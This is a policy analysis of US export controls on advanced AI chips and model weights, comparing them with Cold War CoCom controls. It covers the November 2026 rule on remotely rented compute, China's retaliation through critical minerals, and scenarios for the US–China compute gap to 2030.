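A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million.

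For H200s, the limit is about 758 chips. A data centre that rents 700 to Chinese companies stays below it, at 11.1 million TPP, but one that rents 800 reaches 12.7 million and is covered by the rule. The rule also applies if one data centre rents 700 and another that shares its workload rents 100, because linked data centres count as one. For B200s, the limit is only about 333 chips, so the rule becomes stricter as chips improve unless officials raise the TPP threshold. The rule also deals directly with the problem of combining weaker chips.

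Several provisions make evasion harder. A data centre operator can need a licence if it later switches its chips to Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export. American chips remain covered when they are built into a foreign server, however small their share of the server's value. The rule also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

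Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule relies on data centres' need for more chips rather than treating renting itself as an export. This limits American power, because an operator with no plans to buy more from American suppliers has less to fear.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American officials think these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports.

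Other parts tighten checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for outside designers, to stop Chinese companies from ordering them through intermediaries.

The rule still has some gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model. A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training a large model, because training needs fast links between chips, but well enough for running one.

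The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It may also slow other customers. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected it to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia.

Unlike section 5(k), the November rule bases its exemption on the buyer's nationality, so a Singaporean company gains nothing if Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, improves its inspections. A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, but passing one would bring no benefit under the rule.

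### Model weights

The weights of a large AI model fit on a few hard drives, and a copy works as well as the original. CoCom also controlled information, since its lists included software and technical drawings. But Soviet engineers still needed years of work to turn a stolen drawing into a product, while stolen weights are ready to run on suitable chips.

The Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025, in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of the most advanced models, defined by the amount of computation used to train them. BIS limited the entry to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted any that were less capable than the best model whose weights were already public.

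The same rule sorted countries into three tiers for exports of chips and weights. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) explains that exports to the first tier were exempt from licensing, while officials would normally approve exports to the second and refuse those to the third, which included China. The first tier consisted of 18 allies and partners. Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey, all former members of CoCom, were in the second tier, where each country had a quota of 790 million TPP.

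Companies and several allied governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, around when most of it was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the earlier rule, including 4E091, so the United States no longer has an export control specific to model weights.

This probably matters less than it seems, because an AI company that sells access to a closed model already has a strong commercial reason to keep the weights secret. The control would mainly have affected where the company could store them abroad. It would not have stopped a thief, so protecting closed weights depends mostly on computer security.

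Export licences can't control open-weight models, because anyone can download them. A week after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, have since published most of the strongest open models, which trail the best closed American models by months. CoCom tried to keep technology from reaching the Soviet Union, and never had to deal with a target that published its own.

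Encryption software is a closer precedent than anything on CoCom's industrial list. The United States restricted its export until 1999, and according to CEPA, foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the restrictions ended. Buyers could get good encryption from other countries, so the controls mainly affected who sold it. Controls on American open-weight models would have the same weakness as long as comparable Chinese models are free.

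Controls on chips keep some of their value even when a model's weights are public, because chips still limit what someone can do with the model. A company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies, and run them faster, than one with 1,000. The controls affect how much people can use a model more than whether they can use it at all.

### China as a target

The Soviet bloc depended on Western technology and sold the West mostly raw materials. China sells about a seventh of the world's exported goods, and its customers include every country that would have to join a new export control regime.

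China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals. In September 2025 the United States extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced broad controls on rare earths, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much like the American foreign direct product rule. The two governments then settled. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that the United States suspended its rule for a year, while China suspended the October controls and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

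The American rule had been in force for six weeks. The Soviet Union could threaten to buy machines elsewhere, but it never forced the United States, by withholding materials, to withdraw a major control. A coalition would spread the damage from Chinese retaliation across its members, but it would also give China more countries to single out.

Soviet industry wasted much of the technology it acquired, whereas Chinese companies often improve on what they acquire. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives the example of Huawei, which observers called crippled after American sanctions cut it off from key suppliers. Huawei moved into new products and built its own operating system, and Lind and Mastanduno judge that it came back arguably stronger. Lewis likewise thinks that American limits on computer chips in the 1990s encouraged China to invest in its chip industry, which now ranks third by output. The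 limits were probably only one reason, since China would have wanted a chip industry anyway.

China could also restrict its own technology. In August 2020 it added certain recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. It could do the same for advanced models, or tell companies to stop publishing weights. Foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded but get no new ones. Both sides would then have export controls on AI, and third countries would have to deal with two licensing systems.

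### The compute gap to 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares two policies to estimate what tighter controls could achieve. It measures the computing power installed in the United States against all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump strikes a deal with China that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud providers. In the second, the US government strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that the US government closes existing loopholes. Each has a version in which China struggles to expand its own chip production and one in which it succeeds.

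| American lead in computing power | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 depends more on Chinese production than on anything else. The main argument against controls is that they push China to build its own industry faster. If that is entirely right, strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese production and a deal keeps it weak. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement still gives a larger lead in 2027. If controls have no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement gives a larger lead in both years.

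On these figures, strict enforcement never leaves the United States with a smaller lead by 2030. But the figures end in 2030, and a Chinese industry that had learned to do without foreign suppliers would keep growing after that. The figures also leave out the revenue American companies would lose. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will keep the government from committing to either policy.

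### Would a short lead be enough?

A lead in computing power matters most if AI soon starts to improve itself. Companies already use AI to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group thinks the full version, in which models build their successors without people, is not yet possible but may be close.

Anthropic and others who favour strict controls argue that the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive advantage, so a lead of a few months might be enough. They add that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. CoCom's members wanted to delay the Soviet Union while their own industries went ahead at full speed, and they never used controls so that they could slow down themselves.

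Huang and others reply that self-improvement is another step in the technology's ordinary progress. They argue that cutting China off would hasten its independence and end the influence that comes from being its supplier.

Recent events count against the second half of that reply. The United States allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, and the Chinese government discouraged or delayed both. American controls may well have strengthened China's drive for self-reliance when they began, but the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that allowing sales did not appear to be changing it.

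Lind and Mastanduno's doubts about controls depend on the contest being long. The Soviet Union remained dangerous despite its technology gap because weapons can be good enough without the best chips. If AI develops gradually, the same reasoning applies to China, and a delay of a few months will mean little by the 2030s. But if the first country to reach full self-improvement in AI gains a lasting lead, bad leaks in the controls ten years later won't matter much.

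CoCom's record can't settle whether a lead in AI would be decisive, because none of the technologies it controlled could design their own successors. The best evidence would come from the AI companies. The case for a decisive lead would grow stronger if the companies with the most chips started to improve their models much faster than rivals with fewer, and the gap kept widening. It would grow weaker if the rivals kept catching up within months, as the makers of open-weight models have so far.

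### What carries over

| Feature of CoCom | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large, specialised machines | Yes | Few companies make advanced lithography machines, and they are hard to hide |
| Control through servicing and spare parts | Yes | Chipmaking equipment needs regular work by the manufacturer |
| Technical thresholds | In part | Officials can score chips, but performance rises and companies design around the measure |
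| Tracking goods after delivery | In part | Chips have serial numbers, but they are small, numerous and easy to resell |
| Conditions on who uses a computer | In part | The November 2026 rule covers rented chips, but depends on data centres wanting more of them |
| Control of secret know-how | In part | Companies can guard closed weights, though security matters more than licensing |
| Denial of software | No, for open-weight models | Anyone can download them, and many of the best are Chinese |
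| A target with little economic leverage | No | China can withhold critical minerals and access to its market |
| A target that wastes what it obtains | No | Chinese companies absorb foreign technology and improve on it |
| Decades in which to build institutions | Uncertain | The contest may be long, or a lead of months may decide it |
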